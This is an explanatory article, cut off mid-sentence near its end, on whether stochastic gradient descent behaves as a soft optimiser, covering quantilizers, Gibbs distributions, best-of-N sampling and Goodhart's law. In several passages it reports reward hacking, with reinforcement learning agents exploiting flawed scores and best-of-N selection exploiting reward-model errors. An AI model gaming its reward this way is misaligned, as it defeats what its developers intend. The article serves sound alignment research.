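# Stochastic gradient descent as a soft optimiser: what the connection claims and what evidence supports it

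## What it means to call SGD a soft optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. It starts from random settings and makes many small corrections, each based on a few randomly chosen examples, that gradually reduce the network's error. A soft optimiser chooses at random among options, with better-scoring options more likely, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. Several groups of researchers have argued that SGD is a soft optimiser. Many different networks would fit the same training data, and these researchers think the trained network is more like a random draw from the good ones than the result of a search for the best one.

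The idea has separate roots in statistical physics, Bayesian statistics and AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Fischer and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "Stochastic gradient descent as a soft optimizer" as a heading in *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, which came out of the AI Safety Camp research programme. They argued that soft optimisers may seem artificial but are "already being used all the time". People who describe SGD this way make at least three different claims, and distinguishing them requires some background on what SGD does.

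### How SGD trains a network

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write θ for the whole list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, which might be a photograph. The training set S consists of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their correct answers y₁, …, yₙ. For each example a function ℓ measures how wrong the network's output is, and the loss is the average over the training set:

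L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Training means looking for weights that make L small. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Going through all n examples for every step is expensive. SGD therefore estimates the gradient from a random subset of B examples, a minibatch. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the standard rule, which in this notation is

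θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where Lₖ is the average loss on the k-th minibatch. The number η is the learning rate, which scales the length of each step, and B is the batch size. The minibatch gradient is right on average, but any single one is off by some amount, and by more when B is small. Two runs from the same starting weights will drift apart if they see different minibatches.

The start is random too. Before training, a program draws each weight from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. In plain SGD all the randomness comes from these two places, the starting weights and the minibatches, and it matters a good deal below which of the two a given claim relies on. (Engineers mostly use refinements of the rule, such as Adam, and change the learning rate as training goes on. Fischer and colleagues conjecture that their picture survives these changes, but their derivation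 covers only the plain rule with a constant η.)

### Many networks fit the same data

Different weights can fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its training set is a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any weights (w₁, w₂) that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). On a new input, (1, 0), these three solutions predict 1, 2 and −5, and the training data gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

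Modern networks are usually in this position on a vast scale. They are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often far more. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible answers. The number of complete input-output tables that match all 992 examples, whatever answers they give elsewhere, has about 430 million digits. Virtually none of those tables get even half of the remaining sums right.

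Trained networks tend to do well on inputs they weren't trained on. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, surveys the usual explanation. Adding a penalty for complicated solutions to the loss is one way to get sensible ones, but networks seem to generalise well even without one. So the training method itself must have an implicit bias, meaning that it favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

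The implicit bias is easy to calculate in the two-weight example. With squared error, the gradient is always parallel to (1, 1), so every step changes both weights by the same amount and keeps their difference constant. A run that starts at (a, b) ends at w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2 and w₂ = 1 − (a − b)/2, the perfect fit nearest to the start. Vardi notes that the same holds for linear regression in general. In the example, the final prediction on (1, 0) is w₁, so it depends on where the run started.

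A training method can have a strong implicit bias without being soft, because implicit bias does not always leave room for chance. One example is gradient descent on logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent eventually approaches the boundary with the widest margin on either side, whatever the starting weights, though it may take extremely long to get close.

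Different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both turn x into 6x. Real networks have many such redundancies, and Huang and Deng list two. Swapping hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and so, in many common networks, does scaling up the weights into a unit while scaling down the weights out of it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to its function. Some functions correspond to a far larger share of all weight settings than others, so random weights produce them far more often.

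This affects what "a random draw from the good networks" could mean. Drawing uniformly from all the addition tables that fit the data would almost always give garbage, and Belrose and Pope take the success of real networks as strong evidence that SGD does not do this. Drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit may give quite different results. Anyone who claims that SGD samples therefore has to specify a base distribution, which is the distribution over options before any optimisation. For networks, this is usually the distribution of the random initial weights.

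### Maximisers and soft optimisers

Suppose someone new to a city is choosing where to have dinner from a list of 200 restaurants with online ratings. The top-rated restaurant is dreadful but has bought its reviews. A maximiser always picks the highest rating, so they will eat there. A soft optimiser who picks at random from the top 20 has a one in 20 chance of eating there, and otherwise gets a well-rated place. Picking at random from the full list gives a one in 200 chance. The soft optimiser's risk is therefore ten times that of picking from the full list, and it would be no higher if a different restaurant were the bad one.

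That last observation is the basis of the quantilizer, a rule for choosing at random from the top fraction of options, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), choosing from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. MIRI's motivating example is an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't mention causing a crash.

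The ratings in the restaurant example are a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the diner wants. Maximising a proxy tends to go wrong even if nobody cheats. Fischer and colleagues write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and suppose that the error averages zero for any fixed option. The option with the highest proxy score will still have a positive error on average, because a positive error helped it score highest. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it. Choosing at random among high scorers weakens the effect, but it also makes the system less useful, as Gillen (2023) notes in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*.

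*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a small numerical example. A text generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the rare, worst output first. Sampling without selection gives an average quality of about 0.74, and maximising the proxy gives 0.4. The cases in between can be calculated from the same figures. A random draw from the top half by proxy score has an average quality of 0.88, better than either extreme. The average falls to 0.80 for the top tenth and to 0.4 for the top fiftieth, which contains only the worst output.

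Language models show a similar curve. A common technique generates N answers and returns the one that a scoring model scores highest, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how true performance first rises and then falls as N grows. However, soft selection among the candidates helped only modestly in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that choose physical actions from images and instructions.

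When SGD trains a network, the options are whole networks and the proxy is the loss on the training set, which may fail to capture what the developers want. If SGD, the standard training method, is already a soft optimiser, it may give developers some protection against a flawed proxy without any change to how they train.

### Three versions of the claim

One version, the Gibbs claim, holds that minibatch noise keeps the weights moving, so that SGD ends up sampling them from a Gibbs distribution. In this distribution, weights become exponentially less likely as their loss rises, and a temperature controls how steeply. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) defend a related view in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. They argue that at a fixed learning rate, SGD balances low loss against a wide spread of weights, and that the learning rate determines the temperature. Huang and Deng point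 out that an exact Gibbs distribution would require noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point, which SGD does not have. Fischer and colleagues make the weaker claim that SGD with a constant step size settles into some bell-shaped distribution of weights around a minimum, which would count as soft whether or not it is a Gibbs distribution.

The posterior claim is that SGD, restarted many times from random weights, arrives at each function about as often as that function appears in the posterior. The posterior is the distribution of functions that remains if we draw initial weights many times and discard every draw that gets any training example wrong. The fraction of draws that remains is P(S). Mingard and colleagues hold that the claim is true to first order, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size. If they are right, the preference for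 functions that generalise comes mainly from the parameter-function map, and SGD itself adds little. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives alignment researchers a further reason to care. If small changes during training can alter how the final network behaves in unfamiliar situations, then early interventions are powerful and a theory has to follow training stage by stage. If the final network were in effect a draw from the posterior, the course of training would matter much less.

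A further claim, about safety, is that because training is soft, it inherits the protection against flawed proxies that soft optimisers such as quantilizers provide. Fischer and colleagues do not assert this, but readers could easily infer it from their remark about soft optimisers being in use "all the time". This claim accounts for most of the connection's practical interest.

The two-weight model shows that one of these three claims can hold when another does not. Its training set has one example, so every minibatch is the whole training set, and the Gibbs claim does not apply because there is no minibatch noise. Training can still match the posterior exactly. Suppose both starting weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero. Training moves their sum to 2 and leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged. Keeping only the random draws whose sum is 2, which gives the posterior, also leaves the distribution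 of w₁ − w₂ unchanged, because the sum and difference are independent. This match depends on the two weights having the same initial spread. If w₁ starts with twice the standard deviation of w₂, training gives an average w₁ of 1, while the posterior average is 1.6.

Conversely, minibatch noise could produce a Gibbs distribution around one solution while a different rule determined which solution SGD reached. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, call the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling a long-standing open question, and they refer to a local steady state of SGD with the caveat "if it exists". A run that had reached a Gibbs distribution over all weights would also have lost any trace of its starting point, but Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, find that with a low learning rate SGD can fit its training data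 while the result still depends on the scale of the initial weights. Noise is also not guaranteed to help. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, find that its implicit bias is beneficial when training reuses examples but not when each example appears only once.

The safety claim depends on different properties: a cap on the density ratio, which is how many times more probable any option becomes after optimisation, and a base distribution that is itself reasonably harmless. A training method with a low enough cap would have the quantilizer's protection even if it resembled neither a Gibbs sampler nor the posterior. Conversely, SGD could match the posterior perfectly and gain almost no protection, because only a tiny fraction of random networks fit a realistic training set and the guarantee weakens in proportion as that fraction shrinks. Taylor's quantilizer also selects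 actions, whereas SGD selects a network that then selects actions, so a softly chosen network could still act as a maximiser.

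## Quantilizers and Gibbs distributions: two formal models of soft optimisation

Quantilizers and Gibbs distributions both start from a base distribution p, which gives each option a the probability p(a), and a score u(a). They turn p into a new distribution Q that favours high scores. In the restaurant example, p gives each of the 200 restaurants the same probability and u is the online rating. A quantilizer caps the density ratio Q(a)/p(a) directly, while a Gibbs distribution controls it through a temperature.

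### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Taylor's quantilizer uses a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the options by score and goes down the list from the top, adding up their base probabilities p(a) until the total reaches q. It then picks one of these options at random. Each has probability Q(a) = p(a)/q, except that if the last option takes the total past q, it gets only the remaining probability, which is less than p(a)/q. Options further down the list get zero. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was before, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls the quantilizer property.

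Now suppose that each option has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a)

where each sum runs over all the options. On the left is the quantilizer's average cost, and on the right is 1/q times the average cost of the base distribution. That is the whole proof. It needs non-negative costs because swapping Q(a) for the larger number p(a)/q would otherwise not be sure to raise the sum.

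Taylor also proved that, of all distributions Q whose average cost is at most 1/q times the base cost for every cost function, the q-quantilizer has the highest average score. Consider a cost function that assigns 1 to a single option a and 0 to the others. The average cost under Q is then Q(a) and the base cost is p(a), so Q(a) can be at most p(a)/q. The same argument limits the probability of every other option. The average score is therefore highest when the top-scoring option gets its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which gives the q-quantilizer.

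The theorem assumes that the designer can sample from the base distribution and that the hidden cost falls in the worst possible place. Its bound covers a single choice and is useful only if the base distribution's average cost is low. If a quantilizer with q = 1/8 makes two independent choices, a particular pair of options can become 8 × 8 = 64 times as probable as under the base distribution, and so can any harm that only this pair would cause. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when the base distribution's ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value.

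### When quantilizing is the right choice

Carey examined what happens if the score can leave out good things as well as bad ones. In this analysis, true performance is the score plus a hidden part, and the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. The demonstrators are decent but not perfect, so the hidden part averages at least −k over what they do. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is on average at least

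(its average score) − k/q

and no other rule has a better guarantee. Quantilizing remains the best choice if the hidden part can be positive but has a known ceiling, although the guarantee is then weaker.

If the hidden part of the goal has no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. An enormous hidden benefit in one option could then offset an enormous hidden harm in another, leaving the demonstrators' average respectable. Any rule that picks the harmful option slightly more often than they do, or the beneficial one slightly less often, could do worse than them by any amount, so only exact imitation is safe. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation, never from anything in between. The argument for quantilizers therefore best suits tasks where the unstated part of the goal is a list of things that could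 go wrong.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right, one rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and one used the score of a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Standard reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw in all three. Quantilizers, which learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human attempts, got better true results than those agents every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, but the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and these were approximations learned from a limited number of attempts.

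We can use the k/q term to choose q. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. A quantilizer's average score is then 1 − q/2, so its guaranteed performance is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q = √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best q is 10% and the guarantee is 0.90. If k is 0.02, the best q rises to 20% and the guarantee falls to 0.80. Gillen proposed setting q in a similar way, from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases of the same kind as before. Developers can get such a bound by testing the proxy on data they held back from training. The more reliable the proxy is on ordinary options, the harder the system may optimise. Gillen's bound is more complicated than k, and the best rule under it is often, but not always, exactly a quantilizer.

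### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N independent draws from the base distribution, is a simpler way to get the same protection. An option a can be selected only if it is among the draws, which has probability at most N·p(a), so the density ratio is at most N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when no two options tie, the exact probability of selecting a is F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N, where F(a) is the base probability of scoring no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the base probability of scoring strictly lower.

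Best-of-N therefore has the guarantee of a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and it doesn't require knowing what score marks the top fraction. By Taylor's optimality theorem, its average score can't be higher than that quantilizer's. With many options, the best of 10 draws is on average at the 91st percentile, while a 10% quantilizer averages the 95th, because all 10 draws miss the top tenth about 35% of the time.

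The choice of N matters, as does the choice of q. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and Block (2025) studied language models whose answers are scored by an imperfect reward model. They proved that best-of-N can be optimal with the right N if the base model covers good answers well enough. They also proved that a large N leads to reward hacking, where best-of-N selects answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Their alternative algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, does not degrade in performance as N grows.

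### The Gibbs distribution

A designer could instead limit how far Q moves from p on average. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖p) = Σ Q(a) · log(Q(a)/p(a))

which is the average logarithm of the density ratio when the options come from Q. It is zero if Q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Every option that a quantilizer might pick has a density ratio of 1/q (leaving aside an option on the boundary), so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.3 for q = 10%. For best-of-N, many papers used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 for N = 10. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however large N is.

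The KL divergence and the largest log density ratio are both Rényi divergences, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they put on extreme density ratios. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-N across this family. As the weight on extremes grows, the bound rises from log N − (N − 1)/N towards log N, the logarithm of the density-ratio cap.

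Suppose the designer wants the Q that maximises

(average score under Q) − T · KL(Q‖p)

where T is the price of moving away from the base distribution. The answer is the Gibbs distribution

G(a) = p(a) · exp(u(a)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ p(a) · exp(u(a)/T)

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take logarithms, which gives u(a) = T · log(G(a)/p(a)) + T · log Z. Putting this into the designer's objective gives, for every Q,

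(average score under Q) − T · KL(Q‖p) = T · log Z − T · KL(Q‖G)

Only KL(Q‖G) on the right-hand side depends on Q. It is never negative and is zero only when Q = G, so the Gibbs distribution is the unique best choice.

This result is older than machine learning. A tutorial, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), proves it in a few lines and credits Kullback for finite sets of options and Donsker and Varadhan for the general case. According to *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025), Zellner later rediscovered it in statistics, where the optimum is the Bayesian posterior, the score of a hypothesis is the log-probability it gives to the data, and T is 1. Developers of language models solve the same problem when they fine-tune a model for high reward with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. *Inference-Time Reward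 Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N that needs no fine-tuning and comes very close to the Gibbs distribution when scores are spread evenly.

The result is soft only if the penalty applies to the whole distribution. A rule that instead gives each option a bonus for being common in the base distribution, then takes the option with the highest total score, always picks the same option. Carey points out that with a continuous range of options, where any single one has a base probability of zero, there is no limit to how badly such a rule can do.

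To use Gibbs distributions for training, replace the score by minus the loss L. The density ratio is then

G(a)/p(a) = exp(−L(a)/T) / Z

where Z is now the average of exp(−L/T) under the base distribution. If the loss is never below zero, exp(−L/T) is at most 1 and the density ratio is at most 1/Z. The quantilizer's proof then goes through unchanged, with Z in place of q. (Gillen generalises q in much the same way, as the average reweighting factor divided by the largest one.) At very high temperatures Z is close to 1 and the base distribution hardly changes. As T falls towards zero, exp(−L/T) vanishes for every option with a positive loss, so Z falls to the base probability of a loss of exactly zero.

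There is no such cap if scores have no upper limit. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution under the base distribution and T = 1, an option that scores 10 becomes about 13,000 times as probable as before, and one that scores 20 about 300 million times.

### An example with one harmful option

Suppose one option in 1,000 is harmful and scores 10 because of a flaw in the scoring, while the others are harmless and score 0. The base distribution picks each option with equal probability. The table shows how often different rules pick the harmful option.

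| Rule | Chance of the harmful option | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% | 1 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 10 |
| Best of 10 | just under 1% | just under 10 |
| Gibbs, T = 5 | 0.7% | 7 |
| Gibbs, T = 2 | 13% | 129 |
| Gibbs, T = 1 | 96% | 957 |

The harmful option is always in the quantilizer's top tenth, so its probability rises by a factor of 10, from 0.1% to 1%. Under the Gibbs distribution at T = 2, its weight is 0.001 × exp(5), or about 0.148, against 0.999 for all the other options together, which gives it a probability of 13%. Halving the temperature squares the factor exp(5) and raises that probability to about 96%.

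The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the options, whereas the Gibbs distribution also depends on the size of their scores. If the flaw were worse and the harmful option scored 20, the quantilizer would still pick it 1% of the time, but the probability of picking it under the Gibbs distribution at T = 2 would rise from 13% to 96%. Choosing a temperature therefore doesn't cap the risk unless the designer knows how large the errors in the score can get.

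The same numbers illustrate the cap for losses. Let the loss be 10 minus the score, so the harmful option has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 10. At T = 2, Z is about 0.0077 and 1/Z is 129, which equals the density ratio in the table. So a loss with a floor at zero guarantees a cap, but the cap may be too high to be very useful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

KL divergence is an average, so limiting it still allows a few options to have enormous density ratios. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, any KL limit above zero, however small, allows an arbitrarily high average score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

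The proof moves a little probability to extremely high scores. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x² for every x from 1 upwards, the average score is 2. Scores above a million have a probability of one in a trillion and average two million. Raising their probability to one in 10,000 and scaling everything else down slightly increases the overall average from 2 to about 202. The KL divergence is only 0.0017, because it weights the large log ratio by a probability of one in 10,000, but the density ratio for those extreme scores is 100 million. A 10% quantilizer, which can't exceed a ratio of 10, would have an average score of about 6.

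This helps only if the extreme scores reflect real value rather than errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the proxy score can go to infinity while the true value is no better than the base distribution's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. But if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

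Quantilizers don't fully escape the problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that draws from the base distribution but keeps only options with a proxy score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough, the average true value falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the tails matter. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are also more than five above it. Because extremes become rare so quickly, a high proxy score most likely comes from a moderately good option with a moderately large error in its favour. With heavy tails, it more likely comes from one extreme error. The quantilizer's guarantee still limits the harm in that case, but very hard selection no longer brings any benefit.

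To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the networks that score answers when developers fine-tune a language model on human feedback. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. Using the best one for 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by less than 0.03.

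They don't conclude that the KL penalty is enough, because errors and true values are probably not independent. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value and is never heavy-tailed, but only mediocre options have any error at all. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks mediocre options whose errors happen to raise their scores. A KL limit does control one kind of error, the gap between the loss on the training set and the loss on new data from the same source. For losses with an upper limit, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* proves that with high probability this gap is on average at most T · KL(Q‖p) plus terms that don't depend on Q. The Gibbs distribution minimises the sum of the training loss and this bound.

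### From options to networks

In training, the options are settings θ of the weights, the base distribution p is that of the random initial weights, and the score is how well the network fits the training set S. The posterior keeps only the random draws that fit all of S, which are a fraction P(S) of the total, so the surviving weights have the distribution

Q(θ) = p(θ)/P(S) if θ fits all of S, and 0 otherwise

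This is exactly a quantilizer with q = P(S). The networks with zero training errors all have the top score, and Q draws from them in proportion to p. The same holds for functions, because a function's probability is the total probability of the weights that compute it. Each function that fits the data becomes 1/P(S) times as probable as it was at initialisation, and all other functions get probability zero. So the posterior over functions, which Mingard and colleagues compare with SGD, is also a quantilizer.

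Taylor's guarantee therefore applies to the posterior. For any non-negative cost function on networks, the average cost after conditioning on the data is at most 1/P(S) times the average over random networks. Suppose the training set has ten yes-or-no questions, and random networks get each one right half the time, independently of the others. Then P(S) is 1/1,024, and the average cost can grow by a factor of at most 1,024. P(S) is far smaller for realistic training sets, so the guarantee is far weaker.

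When the answers are numbers, the quantilizer needs a tolerance for the identity to apply. In the two-weight model from the introduction, the weights must sum to exactly 2, which a random draw has zero probability of achieving. If both weights come from a standard normal distribution and a sum between 1.9 and 2.1 counts as a fit, q is about 2%. Halving the tolerance roughly halves q and doubles the cap on the density ratio, so requiring a perfect fit removes the cap.

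A Gibbs distribution over weights also allows networks that don't fit the data perfectly. Its normalising constant Z is at least P(S), because every network with zero loss contributes its full base probability to the average and the others add a little more. Its cap of 1/Z is therefore never higher than the cap of 1/P(S) for networks with zero loss, and it gets lower as the temperature rises. In practice, the noise in SGD would have to set that temperature.

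None of this proves that SGD samples from either distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models optimisation as conditioning on a high score, but warns that SGD has too many inductive biases for this model to be accurate.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximiser?

One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a maximiser that can use only about log₂(1/q) bits to specify its choice, so if a maximiser would be dangerous even with only a few bits, a quantilizer would be too. In a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, the first draw from the top fraction q will probably appear within a few times 1/q entries, so its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down. A maximiser with a few more bits than that can specify this entry, and so do at least as well as the quantilizer's threshold. The reverse also holds if the base distribution gives more probability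 to options with short descriptions. The best option with a description of b bits then has a base probability of around 2^(−b), so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will pick something at least as good. A 10% quantilizer corresponds to 3.3 bits, and one that picks from the top millionth corresponds to 20.

The equivalence is sound up to those few extra bits, but it ignores the base distribution that the bits select from. For example, almost all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that starts from random commands needs an extremely small q to make any coffee, and at that point it offers little protection. If the base distribution instead imitates people who steer the robot by remote control and succeed half the time, a 25% quantilizer would do better than they do, using only two bits to choose among things a person might have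 done. MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a system that only needs a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is a bizarre action under the base distribution.

For trained networks, the bits come from the training data. The ten yes-or-no questions above supply ten bits, one for each answer. The base distribution is more like the twitching robot than the remote control, since almost all random networks are useless, and they are harmless mainly for that reason. Fitting the data removes the useless networks, so the safety of the result depends on how common harmful networks are among those that fit. If one random network in ten million fits the data, and one in a billion fits it but has a dangerous flaw, then 1% of the networks in the posterior have that flaw.

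## How minibatch noise can produce a Gibbs distribution

SGD keeps moving the weights as long as its learning rate stays constant. The gradient moves them toward lower loss, and the errors in the minibatch gradients add random movement. After enough steps the two effects can balance, and the probability of finding the weights in any given region stops changing. The weights then follow a stationary distribution. If the noise is simple enough, this is a Gibbs distribution, and the learning rate and batch size set its temperature.

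### From minibatches to a stationary distribution

Hold the weights θ fixed for a moment and pick one training example at random. Its gradient equals the true gradient ∇L(θ) on average. Write C(θ) for the covariance matrix of its error, which records how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. Averaging over B examples divides this covariance by B, just as averaging repeated measurements does. The minibatch gradient is therefore the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero and covariance C/B. (This holds when the batch is a small part of the training set. A batch containing all n examples has no error.) For reasonably large B the error roughly follows a bell curve, so one step of SGD is

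θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + (η/√B) · ξₖ

where ξₖ is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance C.

If η is small, the weights barely move in one step, and the run looks like continuous motion. Count each step as η units of time. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps, and each adds noise with covariance η²C/B, which makes ηC/B in total. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, write this as a stochastic differential equation,

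dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) · R dW

where R is a matrix with RRᵀ = C, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance in each direction grows by one per unit of time.

Now suppose that the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, so that C is σ² times the identity matrix. Let ρ(θ) be the probability density of the weights. The gradient carries probability downhill, a flow of −ρ∇L. The noise spreads probability from crowded regions into emptier ones, a flow of −T∇ρ with T = ησ²/(2B). In the stationary distribution these flows cancel everywhere:

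ρ∇L + T∇ρ = 0

Dividing by ρ gives ∇log ρ = −∇L/T. So log ρ equals −L/T plus a constant, and

ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T), with T = ησ²/(2B)

This is the Gibbs distribution. (Jastrzębski and colleagues print a temperature four times as high, which doesn't follow from their own equation. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, give T = η/2 for the case where σ² and B are both 1, in agreement with the formula here.)

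The Gibbs distribution in the previous section multiplied exp(−L/T) by a base distribution p, but the one here has no such factor. In effect, its base distribution is flat, with the same density at all settings of the weights, however large. A flat distribution over an unlimited space can't add up to 1, so Jastrzębski and colleagues require either that the weights stay in a bounded region or that the loss grows without limit, for example because it includes a penalty on large weights. The usual penalty, (α/2) times the sum of the squared weights, multiplies the density by a bell curve with variance T/α for each weight, which then acts as the base distribution. With α = 0.0005, the variance is 2 at T = 0.001 and 0.2 at T = 0.0001.

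So the base distribution in the Gibbs claim comes from the penalty, whereas in the posterior claim it comes from the random initial weights. Any cap on the density ratio would be relative to the Gaussian defined by the penalty, which narrows as the temperature falls.

### Why larger steps and smaller batches raise the temperature

Doubling η quadruples the variance of the noise in each step but halves the number of steps SGD needs to travel the same distance downhill, so the variance accumulated over that distance doubles. Halving B also doubles it, because the variance of the gradient error doubles. If σ² = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50 give a temperature T of 0.001. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size raises T to 0.002, and doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it at 0.001.

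Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether only the ratio η/B matters. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. First they cycled the batch size between 128 and 640 with η fixed at 0.005, then they cycled η between 0.001 and 0.005 with the batch size fixed at 128. The ratio covered the same range both times, and the learning curves were similar. When they moved from a batch size of 50 to a larger one, raising η in proportion to B reproduced the original learning curve more closely than raising it in proportion to √B.

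In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They found that the batch size that gave the best accuracy on new images rose in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude.

These experiments support the stochastic differential equation, but they are not evidence of a Gibbs distribution, because η and B enter the equation only through their ratio, whatever form C takes. More specific predictions depend on C. Jastrzębski and colleagues also derived a relation between η/B, the loss and the width of the minimum by assuming that C equals the matrix of curvatures. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) reports numerical results suggesting that this relation may not hold beyond that special case.

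Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which in this picture gradually cools the system. Ozgul and colleagues studied cooling on losses that have many local minima and that split, after a suitable rotation, into a sum of terms with only a few coordinates each. They proved that, under some technical conditions, SGD with a falling learning rate gets close to the lowest possible loss in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. With a small fixed learning rate, the number of steps can grow exponentially. The proof uses Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction instead of noise from real minibatches.

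### Adding noise on purpose

SGD's noise is a by-product, but an algorithm can also add noise deliberately to sample from a chosen distribution. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) does this for a Bayesian posterior, which is proportional to a prior density over the weights times the probability that those weights give to the training answers. This is a smoother version of the posterior in the introduction, which discards every random draw that gets a training example wrong. If the loss on each example is minus the log-probability of the correct answer, Welling and Teh's posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), which is a Gibbs distribution with T = 1/n.

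One step of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

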